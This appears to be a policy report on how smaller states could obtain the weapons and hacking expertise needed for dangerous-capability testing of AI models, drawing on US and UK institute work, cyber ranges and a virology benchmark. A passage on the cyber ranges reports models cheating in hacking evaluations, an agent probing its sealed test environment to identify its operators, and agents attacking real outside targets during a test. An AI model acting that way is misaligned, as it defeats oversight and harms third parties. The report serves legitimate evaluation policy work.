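# How smaller states can obtain the weapons and hacking expertise needed to test AI models

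## What it takes to test a model for weapons and hacking risk

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause mass harm, either with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or by breaking into computers. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that run them too. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best known.

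The work depends heavily on people from outside AI. Suppose a company in a middle power (a state with significant economic or technical strength, other than the United States or China) builds a capable model, and the government asks its AI engineers whether the model would help a weapon-maker or a hacker. The engineers can ask it a thousand questions in an afternoon and get fluent answers, but they can't tell which are correct, which contain an error that would ruin the attempt, and which only repeat a textbook. The American and British institutes can call on their governments' weapons scientists and intelligence agencies. Most other governments have fewer such experts, and in some fields they have none.

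### The four ingredients

An assessment needs a threat model, test questions with an answer key, specialists, and facilities. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, harmless experiment that had all four. It took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biology. The researchers wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other sources. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience the task of getting bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model.

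A threat model describes who might attack, what steps they would take, and which step they would need help with. Researchers at Los Alamos assumed an untrained person in an ordinary laboratory, who would find the handwork difficult. The threat model determines what counts as a result. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that for a lone attacker with few means, uplift might be measured by whether they can finish the task with poor supplies. For someone who needs a certain amount of a substance, it would be measured by the yield of a harmless substitute. A test that relies on costly equipment is a poor measure of the danger from a lone amateur.

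*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how detailed a threat model can become. Amazon conducted the study with Nemesys Insights, a private firm that assesses national security risks from AI. For the biological part, the researchers recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in the subject but had not finished a degree in it. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life history and motives and drew up a plan using a search engine or the model. The study covered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

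The answer key is the expert judgement of which answers are correct and which are dangerous. Los Alamos had an unusually good key because it could check results physically. A technician first ran the whole procedure with the same materials to confirm that it worked, and at the end a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass, showed whether a sample contained proinsulin. The key to a written test has to come from people. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two models that anyone can download, describes questions written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some concern laboratory troubleshooting, and only people who have tried the procedure know the answers. Experts also provided the baseline scores. A PhD-level specialist at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. OpenAI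 has not published the questions, which keeps them out of the training data of later models, a protection that public test sets in virology and hacking lack.

Besides writing the answer key, specialists red-team the model, deliberately trying to draw harmful help out of it to measure the risk, and grade what participants produce in uplift trials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists red-teaming and uplift trials as two of the three main methods, alongside automated tests, and warns that the results of both depend on who takes part. The Los Alamos specialists watched over the volunteers' safety and gave a hint to anyone who got stuck. The hints kept the experiment moving but blurred the comparison between the groups. In the Amazon study, one panel graded the science in each plan and another graded its practical side, such as the chance that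 security forces would stop it. Neither panel knew which plans came from people who had used the model.

The Amazon result shows why the grading matters. By one measure, the model gave expert-quality instruction in all four CBRN fields. Yet when the graders compared plans made with and without it, they confirmed a material advantage only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A government with only the quality scores would have warned of a danger in every field. This case fits an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, relayed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails the dangerous-capability test for it, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes.

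The facilities used for testing are wet laboratories, cyber ranges and secure computers. Wet laboratories are equipped for handling chemicals and living material. Cyber ranges are isolated practice networks where testers can measure hacking skill without causing harm. Secure computers are necessary once questions or answers become secret. The Los Alamos exercise took about three days per attempt and also required training, continuous observation and approval by an ethics board. Studies of this kind can take months to plan.

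On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the Los Alamos task, compared with one of the five without it. Ten people are far too few for a statistically significant result, and the researchers present the work as a pilot. They also concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well. While designing the study, they watched a version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly tell people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An observer at the bench would see that mistake immediately, but an engineer reading the transcript might take it for good advice.

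Harmless substitutes of this kind are standard practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, explains that researchers who study real weapons work, or publish what they find, risk breaking national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. So they test similar but benign procedures. Judging how closely the benign procedure resembles the dangerous one again requires someone who understands both.

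### Biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and hacking

The four fields differ in how much of the relevant knowledge is public and in who holds the rest. Roughly, they compare as follows.

| Field | Published | Practical skill | Classified | Main employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Most of the science | Often the main barrier, though experts disagree | A smaller part, including some data on engineered pathogens | Universities, biotechnology firms, public health and defence laboratories |
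| Chemistry | Much of the science | High, especially with the agents themselves | Parts of past weapons work and current intelligence | Industry and universities; defence laboratories for the agents |
| Nuclear weapons | Basic physics | High, and tied to scarce materials | Most of weapon design | Weapons laboratories of nuclear-armed states |
| Hacking | Most techniques | High, but testers can measure it safely | Undisclosed software flaws and state agencies' own tools | Security firms, technology companies, armed forces, intelligence agencies |

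Biology is the most accessible of the three weapons fields for a country without a weapons establishment. The literature is open, the equipment is common, and many countries train microbiologists. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, argues that much of the work of developing biological tests needs no security clearance, since testers can check how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Experts disagree about how much written tests can show. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes hands-on skill as a significant remaining barrier for non-experts but also cites a later analysis that calls this barrier overstated. A good score on a written test is more worrying if the barrier is lower than most assume, and a government can then learn a great deal without a wet laboratory. If the barrier is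 as high as Romero-Severson and colleagues believe, the score is weak evidence and somebody has to pay for bench studies.

Developers have tested models less for chemical risk than for biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion piece for *Time*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) object to using pandemic viruses as a stand-in for all other weapons, because making and using a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps. Chemists are plentiful, but very few have handled a warfare agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make the most dangerous agents only in small quantities and for purposes such as protection, so the people with direct experience mostly work in government defence laboratories.

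The split between open and secret knowledge is sharpest in the nuclear field. Anyone can study the physics, but the engineering of a weapon is secret and the necessary material is very hard to get. A state that has never built a bomb employs nobody who has designed one, but it may have reactor engineers, safeguards inspectors and smuggling experts, who can test quite a lot. Amazon (2025) reported that Nemesys Insights had red-teamed Amazon's models on how non-state groups might acquire or use illicit nuclear and radiological material. The nuclear scenario of Gupta and colleagues likewise covered obtaining material and moving it across a border, but not building a weapon. A private team could run that test, but an answer key for weapon design would need people from a weapons laboratory.

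Hacking is close to the opposite case, because security firms sell penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a client's systems to find weak points, and both the techniques and much vulnerable code are public. Testers can also measure success directly by checking whether a program breaks into a practice network. It is harder to tell whether the test resembles a real attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that most tests measured isolated skills rather than a whole operation, and that results from tests in which the model could read the target's source code did not carry over reliably to targets whose code was hidden. Experienced attackers know which of these differences matter, but many work for intelligence agencies, which do not publish their methods.

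### Classified information and the consent rule

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people it has vetted. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Information usually becomes classified because an official decides it should be, but nuclear weapons data are an exception. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the American category of "restricted data", which is secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the system behind it began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

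People who pass the vetting receive a security clearance and are called cleared staff. Investigators typically look at a person's past, finances and foreign ties, and the process can take months. Cleared staff are still allowed to see only what their job requires. Clearances are national, so a French clearance does not by itself give someone access to American files. Governments need an agreement before they accept each other's vetting.

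A government may also decide to classify a set of test questions drawn entirely from the open literature, because of what *Forbidden Science* (2025) describes as the problem of aggregation: facts that look harmless one by one can reveal a sensitive capability once somebody puts them together. An answer key tends to do this because it gathers scattered knowledge and marks which parts are right.

Governments normally share secrets under the third-party rule, also known as originator control, which bars the recipient from passing the information to another state or to a company without the supplying government's consent. This seriously limits how a middle power can use borrowed expertise. If an ally shares an intelligence assessment of what a certain group is trying to learn, and the institute writes test questions from it, those questions contain the ally's secret. The institute then needs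 the ally's consent to give them to a domestic university or lend them to a third country's institute, and it may be unable to tell the company that built the model exactly which answer caused concern.

### Who should run the sensitive tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi, Trager and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for testing by the state. It compares nine inspection regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft certification, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the inspecting themselves where potential harm was high, risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did most of the inspecting in telecommunications equipment and company accounts, where these factors were weaker. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in AI tests that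 concern national security, need deep access to a model's internal workings and draw on sensitive information. They recommend security clearances for the auditors involved, and would leave audits of company governance, most security audits and simple question-and-answer tests to a private market under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison describes who inspects in each industry and does not measure whether the inspections work better that way. They estimate that a jurisdiction with an AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of staff. A smaller country would have fewer models to test but would still need to cover the same fields. They assume that a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, covering biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and hacking would take almost fifty people, even in a country with one developer.

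Thurnherr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to writing tests. (Stein, Trager and Amin Oueslati co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent.) Thurnherr and colleagues note that some private employees can obtain clearances, but that large-scale work with classified material is difficult for companies and, for the most sensitive material, impossible. Hersman and Nelson go further, contending that AI companies and their advisers cannot understand the threat alone because they lack the state's intelligence. They want joint government and industry teams whose members hold clearances.

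Thurnherr and colleagues themselves give the strongest statement of the opposing view, that much of the risk can be judged from open science. They write that the need for clearances "should not be overestimated". They reserve only one of their three worked examples for public bodies, a test that uses deep access to the model to check whether it gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. They think governments could pay outside groups to develop the other two, which are a trial of whether a model helps people by explaining unclassified biology and a test of its hacking ability run through its ordinary interface.

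In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add a practical objection to relying on the state. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand the newest models, and that private auditors can adapt faster. They also prefer not to concentrate oversight in one institution. They propose mainly private auditing, with governments setting the standards and punishing negligence.

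For a government without a weapons establishment, the open-science view is the more useful starting point. The evidence supports it for biology and for a good part of hacking, but is weaker for nuclear weapon design and for anything that depends on what particular attackers are doing. However much open science a team uses, it cannot tell whether secret material it has no access to would have changed its answer key. Thurnherr and colleagues mention one way around this, in which institutes in the countries with leading AI companies develop and run the most critical tests for other countries. Those other countries would then have to accept results that they could not fully check.

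### Where the private auditors are

States could instead hire private specialists, but there are few of them, and they are concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards. All eight founding members, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, were in those two countries. The founding members don't include every specialist organisation, since Nemesys Insights and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, are missing, and not all eight work on weapons. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full-time on specialised safety testing of the most advanced models. They estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20.

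General AI auditing is a larger business and somewhat more widespread. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government count of 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the United Kingdom, and reports that the founding leaders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors are based in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada. A Canadian or German ministry can probably find someone in its own country to examine a hiring algorithm for bias, but it would have more trouble finding a domestic firm that can grade a model's answers about nerve agents.

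Brundage and colleagues suspect that the clustering may be due more to a lack of third-party testing elsewhere than to political resistance. If so, public contracts could help new firms form. Until such firms exist, a middle power that wants private help will often have to bring it in from abroad. Rules on moving data across borders can hinder foreign auditors, as can governments reluctant to let outsiders examine domestic systems. Export law may also restrict what American specialists can share with their clients.

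## What the American and British institutes can draw on

The United States and the United Kingdom have most of the private specialists and run the two government institutes that other states use as benchmarks. The American institute has little money and borrows expertise from agencies many times its size. The British institute has far more money and a large research staff, which works closely with the country's intelligence agencies and defence scientists.

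### The American taskforce

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. In November 2024, under its earlier name of US AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

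- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks
- the Department of Energy, with ten of the national laboratories it oversees
- Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directs the defence of civilian government networks
- the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health

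CAISI chairs the group. By May 2026 its participants came from more than ten agencies.

The laboratories are the hardest part for another country to match. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain America's nuclear weapons, so their staff could write the answer key on weapon design, which a private team could not do. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has also worked directly with the AI company Anthropic.

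In principle, TRAINS supplies all four things an assessment needs. The NSA tracks what foreign hackers are attempting, which helps in building a threat model. The laboratories have the specialists, the knowledge to write an answer key, and the buildings and computers in which to use it. NIST expects members to lend all of these and to develop tests, assess risks and red-team models together. The remit also covers critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

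The government has published very little about what the taskforce has done, but the Pacific Northwest laboratory has named its two representatives (PNNL, 2024). One is an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and the other leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Presumably they bring in chemists or nuclear scientists when a test needs them. But a laboratory's membership doesn't show how much time its weapons specialists spend with a model.

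### Access to the models

The experts also need models to test. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

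Two features of these arrangements matter a great deal for weapons testing. First, developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can check whether a model is able to answer questions it would normally refuse. Second, the agreements support testing in classified environments, so a cleared specialist can presumably ask a model a secret question without it passing through the company's ordinary systems. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS.

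CAISI itself is tiny, with an allocation of $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The government has also renamed the office, which now appears on its website as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its agreements and earlier reports carry the old name. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House recently asked the office's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will soften the findings to suit the AI industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring more influence and perhaps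 more money.

The $10 million understates American capacity, because the national laboratories and the NSA pay for most of the expertise out of their own budgets. If a middle power without such agencies set up an office of the same size, the office would have very little expertise to coordinate.

### A secret benchmark for hacking

The NSA has had a formal role of its own since the summer of 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science officials.

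Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so testing for those stays with CAISI and TRAINS. It also doesn't mention allied governments, either as partners or as recipients of results.

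The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several weak points in the order, which doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. A major developer could decline to take part. A government store of sensitive details about many companies' models would also attract spies. The briefing notes that the administration has used firmer methods as well, and companies deciding whether to volunteer will have noticed that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability.

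The government met its own deadline. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun. More than a month later the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies had been sued over the missing details (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders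 therefore know the wording of the order and that a framework exists, but not what the tests measure, where the threshold lies or how the government chooses trusted partners.

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Some tasks might rely on unfixed software flaws, which publication would reveal. A developer who knew the tasks could also train a model to do well or badly on them. Some people who want more openness elsewhere also support the NSA's involvement. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) called the agency's expertise critical and asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing.

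Hickok objects that outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has drawn the line sensibly or applies it consistently. The companies will presumably learn their own scores, but their employees without clearances may not, nor may many of the people who defend power grids and hospitals. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks the safety of cars, some of the criteria and records eventually become public.

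*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) concentrates on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, so no outside party with the necessary skill can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres work for the government under contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The extra step would take time and money, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

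The case for keeping the test tasks secret is convincing. It is much weaker for the criteria for trusted partners, which reveal nothing about what the NSA can detect, and for a general description of what a model above the threshold can do. Independent assessors inside the American system wouldn't help foreign governments. If Washington told a Swiss or Japanese ministry that a model fell below the threshold, the ministry still couldn't work out what that meant for its own networks. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

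### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

Published results are the easiest expertise for another state to borrow, but CAISI may have paused them. On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report.

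CAISI has probably published very little since June, with at least one exception. On 23 July NIST published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that CAISI had produced with the British institute, and it updated the page in August. But members of Congress began asking that same month why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News carried an Associated Press report stating without qualification that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

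The exception concerns a Chinese model, as did earlier CAISI reports on DeepSeek. Senator Budd's office praised those reports for steering American businesses away from unsafe products. The two institutes used to publish together on American models too. In late 2024 they released joint results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. A foreign government that wants to know what the newest American models can do for an attacker now gets less information from the United States and depends more on Britain.

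### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had roughly 100 staff in May 2026 and £360 million in government funding. The Associated Press estimates that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of what UK AISI gets each year, which would put UK AISI's annual funding at around $80 million, or £60 million. The £360 million therefore probably covers several years.

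The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down or left jobs at AI companies that pay millions. A hundred people at that salary would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, which most middle powers could afford. A hundred is also about twice the number of auditors that a country with one developer would need under the staffing estimate by Stein and colleagues. The British staff cover more than those auditors would, since they also study fraud, political persuasion and whether AI systems might escape human control.

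Pay is only part of the attraction. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads one of the red teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Some staff describe their time there as a tour of duty. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined, and called the choice expensive. A new institute with no reputation would find it harder to attract people for reasons other than pay.

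Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director in May, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. *Our Research Agenda*, which UK AISI published in May 2025, lists GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as a partner. It also lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the armed forces, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

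For hacking, the agenda explains how these partners contribute. The institute and government cyber experts first identify how AI-driven attacks could do serious harm. For each case, they define what a model would need to do and how skilled a person would need to be to get that help from it. The institute then builds tasks of increasing difficulty, up to roughly professional level. It had more than 80 automated tests by May 2025. Automated tests often miss the best a model can do in skilled hands, so teams of hackers and AI specialists also work with the model directly to look for the most it can achieve and the least human help it needs.

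The chemical and biological team is much less open. The research agenda deliberately leaves out its work, which the institute calls dual-use science because the same knowledge has peaceful and harmful uses. Some results have been published elsewhere. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards. In October 2026 the team published two studies of AI tools for biology, which UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models is an effective safeguard, but further training may undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a biological tool from limited information, which bears on whether restricting access to such tools is useful. Both studies concern published science and software. Dstl's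 contribution to the more sensitive work is not public.

British testing needs novices as well as experts. The agenda describes planned studies in which people with little hacking skill attempt a range of tasks, some participants using an AI model and others only the internet. The Los Alamos researchers used the same design in the laboratory, but studies done on a computer are cheaper and easier to repeat. The institute planned similar studies of crime, with specialists writing the marking scheme.

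Still, the British institute depends on the companies' goodwill. It has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their leading models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. British access to American models has changed since then. The New York Times reported that the institute shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies.

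### The cyber ranges

The British institute's practice networks give the best public view of what it can do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of them, The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. Experts built a chain of 32 steps into it, from a first foothold to the final goal, and the whole chain would take a skilled person around 20 hours. The model must work through the chain without help. Testers record how far it gets, which tells them more than a pass or fail would.

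Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest openly downloadable model at hacking in June 2026, reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best models in earlier tests. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once somebody gave it initial access.

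Real networks are harder to attack than the range, which has no defenders or security software, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a route to the goal that its designers deliberately included. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended bank or ministry. Measured ability also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. The Kimi K3 attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears.

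It has been difficult to stop models from cheating in these tests and to keep them contained. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In another experiment it placed an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) inside a sealed test environment. The agent still worked out the institute's name, some of its recent research and the identity of one of its human operators.

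A more serious failure followed during a routine hacking test, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through its suppliers' software or services. In October it described changes to its security and the work that remained. This happened to one of the best-funded government testers in the world. A smaller state can build a practice network fairly cheaply, but it should expect to spend much more on making sure nothing gets out.

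### What another state could copy

Some of what the two institutes have rests on secrets, and some on money and hiring. The table separates them by ingredient.

| Ingredient | Needs secret access | Needs mainly money and hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Intelligence on what particular attackers are trying to do | Scenarios built from published attacks and the experience of security firms |
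| Answer key | Nuclear weapon design; the NSA's benchmark | Automated hacking tasks; questions on open biology and chemistry |
| Specialists | Cleared weapons scientists and intelligence analysts | AI researchers, biologists, penetration testers |
| Facilities | Computers approved for classified work | Practice networks, testing software, computing time |

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much can be done with the resources in the right-hand column. Its main test of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Experts had to build the practice network, but nothing in its published design depends on classified information. Much of the British testing software is free, including a toolkit called Inspect that other governments already use, and in June 2026 UK AISI began releasing more of the code behind its tests.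 According to the institute, two leading models that anyone can download did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A country with no agreements could test such models to get a slightly dated picture of what the closed ones can do.

It couldn't have produced the comparison with the best American models, because that depended on their developers switching off the safeguards for the test. Secrets and money don't fully explain that access. Beaumont attributes the companies' cooperation to the quality of the institute's work, though as its director he or she may not be impartial. The British government also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian company, that commit them to working with it. A middle power has most influence over developers on its own territory, whose models it is also most likely to have to test alone.

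Other states have started to copy the British approach. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute in 2026. The two institutes then agreed to work together on testing methods and to share research findings. Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June. This cooperation means Australia and Germany don't have to develop everything themselves, though it doesn't give either of them a nuclear weapons laboratory.

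The public record probably makes the right-hand column look more important than it is, because institutes publish work based on open sources and hold back work that draws on intelligence. The two columns also overlap in practice. When the British institute hires someone from GCHQ, it pays a salary like any other employer, but it also gets a person who knows whom to ask for classified information and is cleared to receive it.

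### The encryption briefing of December 2026

An unusual episode in December 2026 showed something of how close partners share secret findings about AI. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It gave no details, but urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

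The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". He said that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's work on newer encryption, published a few days earlier, and that there was no immediate threat. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment that the risk could be serious but was not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

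The information had passed from the companies to the NSA and from there to the NCSC. The two countries' AI institutes have had their own agreement since April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. But this discovery went through the intelligence agencies, which have cooperated for decades longer. The third-party rule would also explain why Whitehouse refused to answer for the NSA, since Britain could confirm that the discovery existed but left the explanation to the government that had supplied the information.

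The arrangement gave British experts enough knowledge to vouch for the discovery in public, although Martin doesn't report whether they had checked the mathematics themselves or relied on American work. They could also decide that their existing timetable still held, with the most important systems due to change over by the end of 2030. A government with only the NSA's public warning would have known that something was wrong with some algorithm, but would have had to guess which of its systems to fix first.

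It is unclear whether the United States told any other ally, and Martin doesn't mention any. The most likely candidates are Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement with Britain and the United States. Governments outside that group may have first heard of the problem from the NSA's public warning.

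## Public tests of virology and hacking skill

A government without access to these intelligence channels can still use tests that civilian specialists have written from unclassified knowledge. The best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025. It measures whether a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

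SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the test with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to TIME. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the project, reports that 57 virologists helped to write the 322 questions. Many questions come from problems the virologists met in their own experiments, and many include an image, such as a microscope photograph. The writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. Virologists reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material but cover methods an attacker could also use.

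Each question offers four to ten statements, and the test-taker must choose every correct one and no wrong ones. Someone who judges nine statements out of ten correctly gets no credit for the question. Guessing hardly helps, because ten statements allow more than a thousand combinations.

The project team gave practising virologists questions from their own specialities, excluding any they had written or reviewed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague. They averaged 22.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

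The newest score, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is much higher, at about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship model against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did equally well on VCT-v2, a July 2026 revision that is harder to solve by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably hadn't inflated its score on the original test by much. For both scores, SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and left out any question the model refused, so a member of the public would get less help.

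Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 questions in VCT-v2 that need no image. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1%. A government could repeat this comparison if it could get the questions.

An institute in Canada or South Korea could probably get the questions. *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body whose safety fund supported the test, says that they are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field. The questions aren't published online, probably because of the aggregation problem and the risk that they would end up in training data. Human test-takers can also find published questions. When Zhang and colleagues used two public question sets, a few participants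 came across the exact questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early.

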